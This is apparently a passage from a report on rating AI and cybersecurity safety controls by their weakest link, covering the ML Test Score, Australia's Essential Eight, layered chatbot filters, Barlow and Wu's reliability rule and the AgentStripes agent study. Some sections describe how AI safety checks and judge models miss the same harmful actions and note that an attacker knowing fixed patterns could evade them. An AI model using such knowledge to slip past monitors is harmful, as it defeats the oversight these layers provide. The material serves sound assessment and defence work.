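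*Meaningful Aggregation Functions Mapping Ordinal Scales into an Ordinal Scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) reviews rules for combining inputs that don't share a common scale, so each can be renumbered separately. The only continuous rules that preserve comparisons under such renumbering depend on a single input and ignore the rest, which would defeat the purpose of an overall rating.

Naik and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the minimum requirements matter. They applied their model to 30 public agent programs and varied its settings. Changing the weights and other numbers behind the score affected the final level of at most one program, because the minimum requirements usually decided the result. Lowering the minimum for the safety safeguards by one point changed the level of 13 programs. A designer who takes the lowest level instead of averaging doesn't have to justify the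 distances between levels, but has to set the start of each level much more carefully.

### Where the rule directs effort

The weakest-link rule also gives managers a reason to improve controls they might otherwise neglect, because only work on the lowest control raises the rating.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this kind of incentive in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying round island divided into wedge-shaped plots, where each owner decides how high to build the dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea floods the whole island once it passes the lowest dike, so the height of that dike determines everyone's protection. An owner gains nothing by building higher than the rest and loses protection by building lower. Hirshleifer concluded that shirking is a smaller problem here than when protection depends on the sum of contributions, because a neighbour's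 extra effort can't make up for an owner's shortfall.

A set of AI controls can be only as strong as its weakest one. If a thief could reach the same model weights through a laptop, a backup or a supplier's account, spending more on the best-protected route is pointless. In that case, the weakest-link rule encourages developers to improve their weakest controls, which is also what would make the weights safer.

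Even so, the rule can discourage teams from starting improvements. Suppose the eight-control company raises incident response from Level 2 to Level 3. Weight security, monitoring and incident response are now all at Level 3, so the overall rating stays at 3 until all three reach Level 4. If two teams finish and the third stalls, the two teams' year of work doesn't raise the overall rating. A team that expects a delay elsewhere may sensibly wait, and so may the others. The company can reduce this problem by putting one manager in charge of all three improvements and letting that manager move money between them.

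Hal Varian, another economist, compared three kinds of shared system in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). In the first, reliability depends on everyone's total effort, in the second on the lowest effort, and in the third on the highest. When total effort counts, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does the work and the others leave it to them. When the lowest effort counts, the person with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the reliability for everybody. Adding people then tends to make the system less reliable, because a newcomer may have even less to gain relative to the cost.

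Adding controls to a grading scheme also lowers overall ratings. Suppose each control independently has a 10% chance of being below Level 3. A company graded on eight controls has a 43% chance of an overall rating of at least 3, but a company graded on 20 has a 12% chance. Splitting controls more finely therefore produces lower ratings even if companies are equally safe, so a 2 on a scheme with 20 controls may be no worse than a 3 on a scheme with eight.

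The weakest-link rule wastes effort when the controls don't work like dikes. Suppose six teams search a new model for dangerous capabilities and share their findings. One excellent team may find the flaw that matters, so it makes more sense to improve the best team first than to bring all six up to the same level. In the example of orders and invitations, an engineer following the rule would fix the invitations and leave ten times as many wrong orders.

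The weakest-link rule can misdirect effort even when every control has to hold. Suppose one control works 80% of the time and seven others each work 95% of the time, all failing independently. The chance that all eight work is 56%. Raising the weakest by four percentage points brings it to 59%, while raising one of the strong ones by four points brings it to 58%. Improving the weakest control is therefore the better choice if both improvements take about the same effort, but the rule picks the wrong control if the four points are much easier to gain on a strong one.

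### Google's ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) proposed rating machine-learning systems by the lowest of four section scores. The paper, by five Google engineers, lists 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure, and monitoring after launch. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting and circulating the results, or a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Each section's score is the sum of its points, so the highest possible final score is 7.

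Suppose a team scores 5 for data, 4 for model development, 6 for infrastructure and 1.5 for monitoring. Its final score is 1.5, the lowest of the four. Breck and colleagues describe a system at this level as having had a first pass at being made ready for real use, though it may need more investment. The mean would have been 4.1, within the range they consider appropriate for mission-critical systems.

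"The ML Test Score" takes the lowest of its four section scores as the overall result, on the view that all four sections are important and that teams should have to consider every one to raise their score. This argument is mainly about how to get teams to put in effort. An earlier Google programme had got teams to test their software by giving them a ladder of scores to climb, and the rubric was meant to do the same for machine learning.

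Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams and found the kind of neglect the rule is meant to correct. Several teams assumed that the larger service supplying their data would catch any errors in it. Others thought they didn't need their own monitoring because the engineers of a larger system would notice any problems. Breck and colleagues point out that a small system's errors may be lost in the noise of a large one. A low monitoring score gives such a team a reason to do its own monitoring.

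There is also some support for the idea that every section has to be adequate. Breck and colleagues note that each stage, from collecting data to running the finished model, can introduce errors that show up several stages later. Good monitoring may catch some of these errors, so a strong section may partly make up for a weak one, but a team with no monitoring could miss a fault that its earlier tests didn't cover.

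Breck and colleagues admit that their rule makes an individual's work less visible in the score, and they did not know how this would affect its adoption. An engineer who automates three data tests does not raise the overall score if monitoring is the lowest section. Naik and colleagues, who cite the ML Test Score as a precedent for their own minimum requirements, partly avoid this problem by calculating a separate score. Improvements elsewhere still raise that score, and the agent benefits from them as soon as its developer fixes the safeguard that fell short of the minimum.

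Taking the lowest section score in the ML Test Score protects against neglect of a whole section, but not against neglect of a single important test. Every test within a section is worth the same, so points from one can make up for points missed on another. Breck and colleagues call the test for "training/serving skew" perhaps the most important and least implemented of all. It checks that the model's inputs mean the same in use as they did in training, because teams often calculate them with different code. A team could skip this test, automate the other six in the monitoring section and still score 6 there.

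The engineers checked their descriptions of the scores against several internal systems and found that the descriptions broadly matched people's other impressions of those systems. This supports the wording of the descriptions, but to show that the lowest section score is a better overall rating than the average, the engineers would have needed to compare both with how often the systems failed.

### Australia's Essential Eight

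The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) built the Essential Eight around attackers. The eight strategies protect organisations' internet-connected networks:

- updating applications promptly
- updating operating systems promptly
- requiring more than a password to log in (multi-factor authentication)
- restricting administrators' privileges
- allowing only approved programs to run
- restricting macros, the small programs inside Microsoft Office files
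- turning off risky features in browsers and other software
- making regular backups

Each strategy has requirements for Levels 1 to 3, and ASD defines the levels by the methods and persistence of the attackers they are meant to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation has not met Level 1, so it has weaknesses that even the attackers described there could exploit |
| 1 | People who use widely available tools on any victim with a common weakness |
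| 2 | People who invest more time in a target, for example by phishing for passwords and getting round weak multi-factor authentication |
| 3 | People who rely much less on public tools and adapt to the target's own controls, for example by stealing the tokens that prove a user has logged in |

The attackers at each level are the same for all eight strategies, so Level 2 means the same thing for backups as for software updates. This is a better basis for taking the lowest level than a general description of procedures, which may be much harder to meet for one control than for another. It still relies on ASD's judgement that the requirements match the attackers. ASD bases the requirements on its intelligence work, incident response and simulated attacks, and warns that even Level 3 won't stop an attacker who invests enough time and money.

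ASD tells organisations to reach the same level in all eight strategies before moving any of them higher. It reasons that the strategies complement each other and together cover various threats. According to iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight*, the update that restored Level 0 also introduced this instruction. The older version had told organisations to aim for Level 3 in each strategy. At the time of the update, the government was preparing to make the Essential Eight mandatory for 98 federal bodies.

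The strategies cover different threats, which is a sound reason to improve the neglected ones first. An excellent backup lets an organisation restore its files after an attack but doesn't stop a thief from reading them. The claim that the strategies complement each other is harder to assess. Some of the eight are layered controls. For example, if an employee opens a malicious file, a rule that only approved programs may run can still stop the attack.

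#### Whether the overall rating is formally the lowest

ASD expresses the rule as a test against a target level, which the organisation chooses first. Its *Essential Eight assessment process guide* (2022) requires organisations to implement the eight strategies, and assessors to assess them, "as a package". For an organisation to claim a strategy at the target level, an assessor must find that each control in the strategy is effective or that an alternative meets the same objective. If even one strategy is not implemented, the organisation cannot claim the target level. It should also demonstrate Level 1 before an assessor tests it for Level 2, and Level 2 before Level 3.

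Together, these requirements make the overall rating the lowest of the eight. An organisation with seven strategies at Level 3 and macros at Level 1 would fail the test for Level 2, so it could claim only Level 1. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) uses "overall" in this sense when it reports that 22% of government entities reached "overall Maturity Level 2". The official rule gives the same result as the weakest-link rule, although ASD uses pass-or-fail tests rather than a formula for combining eight grades.

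The equivalence depends on how assessors treat exceptions. In one of ASD's examples, an organisation finds a low-risk server that it can't update. It plans to retire the server within two months, makes someone responsible for the risk and adds strong protection in the meantime. The assessor grants the target level. In another example, an organisation leaves multi-factor authentication off for a cloud service because turning it on would take effort and annoy users. It accepts the risk without adding other protection, so the assessor refuses the target level.

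These exceptions make the rule more sensible, since a well-protected organisation need not be rated Level 0 because of a single old server. They also rely on the assessor to judge whether the substitute gives equivalent protection. ASD tries to limit abuse by requiring a documented reason, a named authority's approval and a new decision within a year.

In October 2026, ASD began replacing the Essential Eight with the ASD Essentials, which has separate chapters for office IT, cloud services and the technology that runs industrial equipment. ASD will maintain both frameworks during the transition. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that organisations will group business functions and assets with similar risks into domains, each with its own maturity rating. A company can then show that its office network is well protected while its factory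 systems are not. ASD presents the change mainly as a way to cover more kinds of technology, so it is not evidence that taking the lowest level had failed.

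## Where the lowest level misleads

Developers often put several controls in front of the same harm, so that it happens only if all of them fail. Suppose a chatbot has three: a filter on users' requests, a filter on the chatbot's answers, and an old list of banned phrases that an employee updates when he remembers to. On their own, they miss 10%, 20% and 70% of dangerous requests, respectively. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.4% of dangerous requests. Without the list, the figure is 2%, so for every 10,000 dangerous requests, the list stops 60 that would otherwise succeed.

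An assessor rates the two filters at Levels 4 and 3 and the list at Level 1, so the overall rating is 1. If the company deletes the list, the chatbot becomes more dangerous, but its rating rises to 3. Averaging has the same fault, since the mean rises from 2.7 to 3.5.

### Shared causes of failure

A defender of the weakest-link rule could reply that layers seldom fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) compare the two extremes in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each failed 10% of the time and were independent, they would all fail at once one time in ten billion. If they always failed in the same situations, they would all fail 10% of the time, and nine of the ten would add no protection.

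Most sets of layers fall somewhere in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the failures that two protective barriers share from those they don't. Extended to three layers, the formula is:

P(all fail) = s + (1 − s) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

Here, s is the chance that a shared cause makes every layer fail at once, and q₁ to q₃ are the chances that each layer fails when the shared cause is absent. In the table below, the chatbot's layers still miss 10%, 20% and 70% of dangerous requests overall, but the shared cause accounts for a growing share of those misses.

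| Requests that defeat every layer for the same reason | Missed by both filters | Missed by all three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A shared cause that affects only 5% of requests makes the three layers together miss about four times as many. A company that tested each layer separately would get the same three miss rates in every row. To find out which row applies, it has to run the same requests past all three layers and count those that get through all of them.

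Even in the bottom row, the three layers together miss 10%, the same as the best layer alone and far less than the worst. Dependence between layers can mean that a weak layer adds no protection, but it is no reason to rate the whole set at that layer's level, as the weakest-link rule does.

The weakest-link rule applies again when the shared cause of failure is something the company runs and could grade. Suppose all three layers read an English translation of each message, and the translation program garbles 5% of dangerous requests. Perfect filters would still miss those 5%, while a perfect translator would cut the joint miss rate from 5.5% to 0.6%. The translator and the group of layers both have to work, so the lower of their two grades is the right one to report. The same is true of a team that writes the rules for every layer, or a manager who can switch them all off. An assessor should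 list these shared dependencies as separate controls.

#### Measurements on AI systems

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different safety checks miss the same actions. The test set included 560 AI agent actions that a check should block. A layer of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% of them, and an AI model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3% of actions, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if they failed independently.

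Yang also calculates that two judges do as well as 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and that the text patterns plus one judge do as well as 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. An extra set of patterns cut the text layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that panels of three judges had let through. Like the banned-phrase list, a crude blocklist of 50 patterns was a poor control that still made the whole system slightly safer. It missed 86% of the actions on its own but caught two or three that each panel had missed, if passing an action to a human doesn't count as stopping it.

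The results come from a fixed set of examples, and nobody was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knew the patterns could write a command that none of them matched. The text layer missed 53% of cases about cloud systems, which the patterns did not cover. Yang found no sign that the patterns and judges tended to miss the same cases, but the joint misses were too few to prove they were independent.

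*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models and found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. A developer that upgrades the models behind two filters could therefore improve each filter but make the pair less independent.

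Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods of training or designing AI systems to be safe. Three that fit easily into current practice, including training on human feedback, had almost all the same weaknesses. For example, each depends on answers being easier to judge than to produce. The analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails differently from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same way. An overall rating based only on the levels of individual controls cannot reflect that preference.

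### Sets of controls that are enough

Reliability engineers have a more general rule, which covers both necessary controls and layered ones. Richard Barlow and Alexander Wu set it out in *Coherent Systems with Multi-State Components* (1978) for systems whose parts can be in several states between perfect and broken. To apply it to safety controls, an assessor finds each smallest set of controls that is enough to prevent the harm. The lowest level within a set is that set's level, because all its members have to work. The highest of these results is the overall level, because one working set is enough:

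overall level = max over all sufficient sets of (lowest level in the set)

Suppose a developer wants to stop its chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen. Its tests of what the model can do are at Level 3, its misuse filter is at Level 4, and its monitoring, in which staff read conversations and cut off dangerous users, is at Level 1. The developer needs the tests to know what to block or look for, but once it has them, either the filter or timely monitoring could prevent the harm.

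| Sufficient set | Levels | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and filter | 3 and 4 | 3 |
| Tests and monitoring | 3 and 1 | 1 |

Barlow and Wu's rule gives an overall level of 3, whereas the weakest-link rule gives 1. Under the weakest-link rule, the developer should improve monitoring, since raising it to Level 4 would raise the rating from 1 to 3. Under Barlow and Wu's rule, that would leave the overall level at 3, because the tests would still limit both sets to Level 3. Raising the tests to Level 4 would raise the overall level to 4.

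An assessor can get the same answer by starting from the ways the harm could happen. It happens if the tests fail, or if the filter and monitoring both fail. The assessor takes the highest level in each group (3 for the tests, 4 for the filter and monitoring) and then the lower of the two, which is 3. This method is probably easier to use, since developers are more likely to have a list of failures they fear than a list of sufficient sets.

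El-Neweihi and Proschan (1978) show in *Multistate Reliability Models* that a system's level always lies between those of its worst and best parts under some mild conditions, one of which is that improving a part never makes the system worse. The weakest-link rating is therefore the most pessimistic possible, and it is right in general only if every control is necessary.

They also report a theorem that giving each part a backup is at least as good as giving the whole system a backup. Suppose one product team has tests at Level 4 and a filter at Level 2, and another has tests at Level 2 and a filter at Level 4. Each team alone is at Level 2 overall. If both products use both teams' tests and filters, and either team's version of each is enough, both products are at Level 4.

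#### Mistakes in the map

The overall level is only as reliable as the assessor's account of how the harm could occur. The pathogen example left out theft of the model's weights, which would bypass both the filter and the monitoring, so weight security belongs in both sufficient sets. If weight security is at Level 2, including it lowers the overall level from 3 to 2, even though the developer's controls have not changed.

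A map can also show a backup that doesn't exist. Suppose the filter drops to Level 1 while monitoring rises to Level 4. The table's sets would still give an overall level of 3, because monitoring appears to back up the filter. But if staff read only the conversations that the filter flags, they never see the ones it misses, and the correct overall level is 1. The weakest-link rule would have given 1 without a map, which is a good reason to use it when nobody knows how the controls depend on each other.

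Barlow and Wu's rule also requires the sufficient sets to be the same at every level, a restriction that Shinmori, Hagihara and colleagues (1989) relaxed. This restriction can be unrealistic for AI, since a filter alone may stop casual misuse, while stopping an expert may take both the filter and monitoring. El-Neweihi and Proschan point out that for two parts the rule can describe only two arrangements, one where both are necessary and one where either is enough. Their own theory allows more than 12 if each part can be in three states.

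The rule gives no credit for extra layers either. The chatbot with layers at 4, 3 and 1 gets a 4 with or without the list of banned phrases. Deleting the list therefore no longer raises the rating, but only testing the layers together can show that the list stops 60 requests in 10,000.

### The length of the list

Longer lists of controls lower the overall rating even when companies are equally careful. If a company has a 95% chance of reaching Level 3 or higher on each control, independently of the others, its overall rating is Level 3 or higher 66% of the time with eight controls but only 13% of the time with 40.

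A designer can therefore change a rating by dividing up the same work differently. An assessor who grades a misuse filter as a single control might give it Level 3. If the scheme lists the website, the mobile app and the business interface separately, the levels might be 4, 4 and 1, and the overall rating drops to 1. Here the split reveals a gap that attackers would look for. But if the designer splits staff training into ten courses, a neglected course on filling in incident forms could also hold the company at 1. A company that writes its own list can raise its rating by merging its worst control with a better one.

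The 13% figure assumes that the controls are independent. The same managers and budgets affect many controls, so the effect is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's 2025 survey of Australian government entities, 22% reached Level 2 overall, although at least 46% reached it on each of seven of the Essential Eight strategies. A single difficult strategy, rather than the number of strategies, could account for much of this gap, because the overall share can't exceed the share that reached Level 2 on the hardest strategy.

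The same survey shows that ratings change with the requirements. In November 2023, ASD tightened Level 2, for instance by requiring phishing-resistant logins and moving a list of blocked programs down from Level 3. The share of entities at Level 2 overall fell from 25% in 2023 to 15% in 2024. ASD had good reason to respond to new methods of attack, and an entity that changed nothing was less safe against them. But a reader who saw only the two percentages might think that entities had become careless.

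### Different companies, same rating

A company with four controls at Levels 1, 5, 5 and 5 gets the same rating as one with all four at Level 1. The first company may need a month's work on one control, while the second has to build nearly everything. Four controls on a five-level scale have 5⁴ = 625 possible profiles, of which 369 (59%) get an overall rating of 1 and only one gets a 5. With eight controls, 83% of profiles get a 1.

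Telukunta and colleagues ran into this problem when they graded 35 publicly documented uses of AI agents. They scored each from 0 to 1 in four areas: control of single agents, interactions among agents, human oversight and operations. All 35 scored 0 for interactions, so taking the lowest score would have given every one of them a 0. The researchers instead used:

index = 0.6 × lowest score + 0.4 × average score

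The index spread the 35 out between 0 and 0.125, but all of them stayed in the bottom band, which ends at 0.25. Because each one's lowest score was 0, the index ranked them exactly as a plain average would have.

The researchers based the scores on public documents and counted missing evidence as missing capability. They think the zeros for interactions reflect a real gap, partly because none of the 22 tools they examined fully covered that area. But they accept that few companies yet run large groups of agents. For a company with a single agent, the zero may mean only that it doesn't need the control.

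Strict rules can also hide how failures differ. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) simulated organisations that had to meet every indicator to reach Level 2. The paper's own framework reached Level 2 in about a fifth of the runs, and two simpler approaches never did. The registry-only approach failed on withdrawing access quickly and on logging what agents did. The light version of the NIST framework failed on limiting the use of patients' data and on drift, the gradual change in a system's behaviour. The paper presents the result as evidence that the scale can distinguish between approaches. But the two simpler approaches received the same rating, so a hospital choosing between them could not tell from the rating that it would have to fix quite different problems.

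The weakest-link rule also lets a minor control lower the overall rating as much as a vital one. If one developer is at Level 1 for staff training, another is at Level 1 for weight security, and both are at Level 4 for every other control, both get an overall rating of 1. A customer worried about theft would have good reason to prefer the first developer.

### Repairs and what they cost

The next table applies five rules to the examples. The gate caps the overall rating at 2 if the first control in the profile is below Level 3. Otherwise, the rating is the average. The last rule treats the chatbot's controls as layers and the four controls as all necessary.

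| Rule | Layers at 4, 3, 1 | After deleting the weak layer | Levels 1, 5, 5, 5 | Levels 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average with a gate | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Average capped at lowest plus one | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 × lowest + 0.4 × average | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Barlow and Wu's rule | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

No single number in the table both avoids rewarding the company for deleting a layer and distinguishes the last two profiles. Only Barlow and Wu's rule does the first, and only the three rules that use an average do the second.

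#### Gates on vital controls

Gates are the most direct remedy when minor controls drag a rating down. If weight security has a gate and staff training doesn't, poor weight security severely limits the rating, while poor training lowers it only a little. For layered controls such as the filter and monitoring, the designer can put the gate on the group and require at least one of them to reach Level 3.

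If the weakest-link rule applies only to vital controls, somebody has to decide in advance which controls are vital. Companies will lobby to keep their weak ones off the list, and they have less reason to improve any control that isn't on it. The scale's designer may also be wrong about where the next accident will come from.

The US defence department's cybersecurity certification sets minimum requirements but gives contractors a deadline to fix some shortfalls. Under the *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor can get conditional Level 2 status with some requirements still unmet, but can't postpone any at Level 1. According to the compliance firm Compass IT Compliance, a contractor needs a score of at least 88 out of 110 for conditional status and can't postpone requirements worth three or five points, apart from an exception concerning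 encryption. Under the Code, a postponed requirement still counts as unmet. Customers can also tell from the word "conditional" that the work is unfinished, which they couldn't tell from a number alone.

#### Caps

A cap is easier to introduce than gates because it doesn't require a list of vital controls. It gives a company with one bad control a higher rating than a company whose controls are all bad, but only by up to the size of the cap. If the overall rating is capped at one level above the lowest control, profiles of 1, 5, 5, 5 and 1, 2, 2, 3 both get a 2.

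Using a cap requires the designer to treat the steps between levels as equal and to choose the size of the cap without much evidence. Minor weaknesses can still lower the overall rating, and removing a weak layer can still raise it. A cap makes sense as a stopgap when the designer doesn't yet know which controls matter most.

#### Compensating controls

When a company can't run a required control, a scheme can count an equivalent substitute towards the level, as ASD does.

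The Queensland Government's *Essential Eight guideline* (2024) distinguishes a compensating control, which achieves the purpose of the original control, from a mitigating control, which only reduces the risk. Suppose a developer's filter can't screen voice messages. Switching off voice messages until the filter works would be a compensating control, while banning users after someone complains about them would only be a mitigating one.

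The Queensland guideline also warns that one Essential Eight control can't by itself compensate for the lack of another. This rule stops a company from counting the same control twice, but it also denies credit where two strategies on the list do back each other up.

This repair takes more work than gates or caps because an expert has to judge every substitute. The judgement is hardest for AI filters, where a substitute may look different but rely on the same underlying model. Testing the substitute together with the remaining layers would provide better evidence than a description of how the substitute works.

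#### Marking controls as not applicable

A company that rents its chatbot from a provider has no model weights to guard, so it would be absurd to rate it Level 1 for failing to guard them. Marking the control as not applicable is an easy fix. But removing a control can never lower the lowest level and will often raise it, so every company has an incentive to claim that its lowest-rated control doesn't apply.

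Queensland's state government found ASD's model too inflexible and uses the "Not applicable" category more broadly. Its agencies can formally accept the risk of a missing control, and should then record the control under that category with evidence of a risk assessment. In an example from the state's guideline, an agency updates 95% of its applications within 48 hours when a flaw is critical, and its security chief accepts the risk for the remaining 5%.

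Accepting that gap may be sensible, but a reader can no longer tell whether an agency has nothing to update or decided not to update it. ASD keeps the label for controls that don't apply to the system, and treats a strategy as not implemented if the owner has only accepted the risk. A separate label such as "risk accepted", with the name of the person who accepted it, would give agencies the same flexibility without hiding the choice.

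#### Publishing the profile

Publishing all the levels beside the overall rating restores the information that the single number leaves out. A customer can then see that an overall rating of 1 comes from staff training and decide that this doesn't matter to them. This repair can be combined with any of the others, and it requires no new assessment because the assessor already has the levels.

Publishing the level of each control makes an attacker's work easier. ASD doesn't name the entities in its report to Parliament, because details of an entity's security could make it a target. A developer that publishes a level of 1 for weight security shows thieves where to start, although they could also infer from a published weakest-link rating of 1 that at least one control is weak. The developer could show the full profile privately to customers and regulators and publish only the levels that would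 not help an attacker.

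## Whether assessors agree and whether ratings predict outcomes

Whether assessors agree and whether ratings predict outcomes are separate questions. Two assessors might both rate a misuse filter at Level 4, yet Level 4 filters might let through as many dangerous requests as Level 2 filters. Agreement is the first thing to check, because a rating that depends on which assessor gives it is a poor guide to a company's future accidents.

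### How the weakest-link rule magnifies errors

Suppose a company has eight controls that are all truly at Level 4, and an assessor has a 10% chance of rating each one a level too low. If the errors are independent, the assessor rates all eight correctly 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. In the other 57% of cases, at least one control gets a 3, so the company gets a 3 overall under the weakest-link rule.

| Rule | Chance that the overall rating is below 4 |
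|---|---|
| Lowest level | 57% |
| Mean, rounded down | 57% |
| Median | 0.5% |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest level | Under 0.1% |

Averaging helps only if the scheme doesn't round down, because one mark that is a level too low reduces the mean of eight controls from 4 to 3.875, which rounds down to 3. Longer lists make the problem worse, and with 20 controls the lowest mark is wrong 88% of the time. A scheme with eight controls gets the overall rating right 90% of the time only if each mark is right 98.7% of the time.

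If the assessor is as likely to mark a control one level too high as one level too low, the individual marks are right on average, but the overall rating is still too low 57% of the time. It is too high only if the assessor overrates all eight controls.

The weakest-link rule magnifies random rating errors most when all the controls are at the same level. If seven controls are truly at Level 4 and one is at Level 2, one-level errors on the seven don't change the overall rating, which is wrong only when the assessor misjudges the weak control. The rule gives companies a reason to even out their levels, and as they do, the overall rating becomes more sensitive to random error.

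A company with only one weak control can raise its overall rating by inflating a single mark. The developer with eight graded controls has incident response at Level 2 and its next-lowest controls at Level 3. If a manager falsely convinces the assessor that the weekend team has practised the emergency procedure, the overall rating rises from 2 to 3. If the overall rating were the mean of the eight levels, the same exaggeration would add only an eighth of a level. Under the weakest-link rule, claiming Level 5 for incident response would still give an overall rating of 3, because the next-lowest controls are at Level 3.

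A second assessor who rechecks only the lowest marks could miss a false one. If the manager gets incident response falsely marked at Level 4, weight security and monitoring become the lowest controls, and the assessor would not recheck incident response. Rechecking two of the eight controls at random would include the false mark only a quarter of the time. It would be better to also recheck any control whose level has risen since the last assessment and any with thin records.

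### AgentStripes

In AgentStripes, published in October 2026, Naik and colleagues tested how far assessors agree about AI agents. Their scale gives one released version of an agent between zero and seven stripes, based on 40 capabilities in 12 areas. These capabilities include requiring a person to approve actions with real-world effects and reporting errors instead of hiding them.

The evidence behind each rating, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), determines how much credit it earns.

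| Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three capabilities that only files can show) |
| The developer's own test runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| The assessor's tests, or tests by an independent third party | 1.00 |

The score is a weighted average of the credits:

score = 100 × Σ(wᵢ × rᵢ/3 × eᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

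Here, rᵢ is the rating of capability i and eᵢ is the credit for its evidence. The weight wᵢ is 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much harm a weakness could cause. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one in the code, which scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. Naik and colleagues therefore also report the ratings and the evidence separately.

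Every 12.5 points earn one stripe, but three gates can hold the agent back:

- An agent gets no stripes if it fails any of four basic requirements, such as instructions for running it.
- It gets at most one stripe if any of its main safeguards is less than adequate.
- It gets at most two stripes unless test runs show that the safeguards work.

#### The 30 agents

Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 popular, recently updated agent programs on GitHub, all written mainly in Python. Software first collected facts about each program, such as whether the code contained a password, then compiled up to 90,000 characters of its documentation and code into a dossier. Three language-model judges rated the 40 capabilities and quoted their evidence. Nearly all the judges were runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The software discarded any quotation it could not find in the files. A capability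 needed at least two accepted ratings, and its score was the median.

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Two stripes | 1 |
| One stripe | 17 |
| Undecided between one and two | 3 |
| Undecided between zero and one | 9 |

Nobody ran the programs for these ratings, so no program could get more than two stripes. The 12 undecided results came from missing evidence, not from ratings that were too low. In 19 of the 22 cases where the judges could not rate a gate capability, the relevant code or data file was in the release but not in the dossier. In the other three, the instructions for running the program were in the part of the introductory document that the software cut off.

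#### Repeating the assessment

New panels of judges then reassessed the programs. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when assessors always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| Comparison | Same level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| New panel, same dossiers | 27 of 30 | 0.79 |
| New panel, mostly different dossiers | 11 of 22 | 0.09 |

The first result compares well with human assessors. In *Benchmarking Kappa* (1999), Khaled El Emam analysed ratings of 70 software processes from 19 projects in seven European organisations. He proposed treating kappa values below 0.45 as poor agreement and values above 0.62 as substantial. On his scale, 0.79 would be good and 0.09 very poor, though the comparison is loose because his assessors rated single processes, not whole products.

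Even with different dossiers, the two panels gave a capability the same rating 84% of the time when both rated it, and they almost never differed by more than one point. Their overall levels diverged mainly because one panel could rate a gate capability that the other had to leave blank. High agreement on individual ratings is therefore not enough to show that the overall levels are reliable, so a scheme's designer has to measure agreement on both.

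Choosing the evidence differently also changed ratings of the safeguards themselves. For nine programs, Naik and colleagues put files whose names suggested safety checks into the dossiers first, then added other code. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, compared with six when a new panel read the same dossiers, though no final level changed. A human assessor with three days makes the same kind of choice about evidence when picking which staff to interview.

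The judges also often disagreed on two of the safeguards, whether an agent reported its failures and whether it separated instructions from untrusted text. They agreed much more on whether dangerous actions needed approval. Nine of the one-stripe results were due to a single safeguard rated below the minimum.

#### What set the levels

Most of the final levels depended on the minimum requirements rather than the weights. When Naik and colleagues randomly varied both in 2,000 trials, ten levels changed in a typical trial, compared with at most one when they varied only the weights.

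Most programs that passed the basic requirements did so partly on documentation, for instance because their instructions looked complete, although nobody had tried them. Requiring evidence from code for every gate capability except the description of the agent's purpose would have a similar effect, changing 12 of the 30 levels.

Naik and colleagues set all these minimums by their own judgement, without outside experts. They also revised the rules after seeing results for the same 30 programs. Under the earlier rules, 26 programs had one stripe and four had two. Under the new rules, nine have none, 20 have one and one has two, if each undecided program gets the lower of its possible levels.

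Naik and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested their own method, used no human assessors, and relied on judges from a single model family, which may all make the same mistakes. The software confirmed that 99% of the quotations existed, but nobody has checked whether they support the ratings. Above all, the team has no data on how the agents perform in use. They write that they cannot support any claim that more stripes mean fewer failures until they complete a further study.

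### Self-assessment in the Australian government

Organisations that grade themselves have a stake in the result, unlike the language-model judges. ASD's yearly survey on the Essential Eight relies on entities' own answers. In 2025, 180 entities responded, or 94% of those surveyed. The table shows the share that reported Level 2 or higher.

| Strategy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
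| Updating operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restricting administrators' privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Allowing only approved programs | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restricting macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Turning off risky features | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| All eight | 25% | 15% | 22% |

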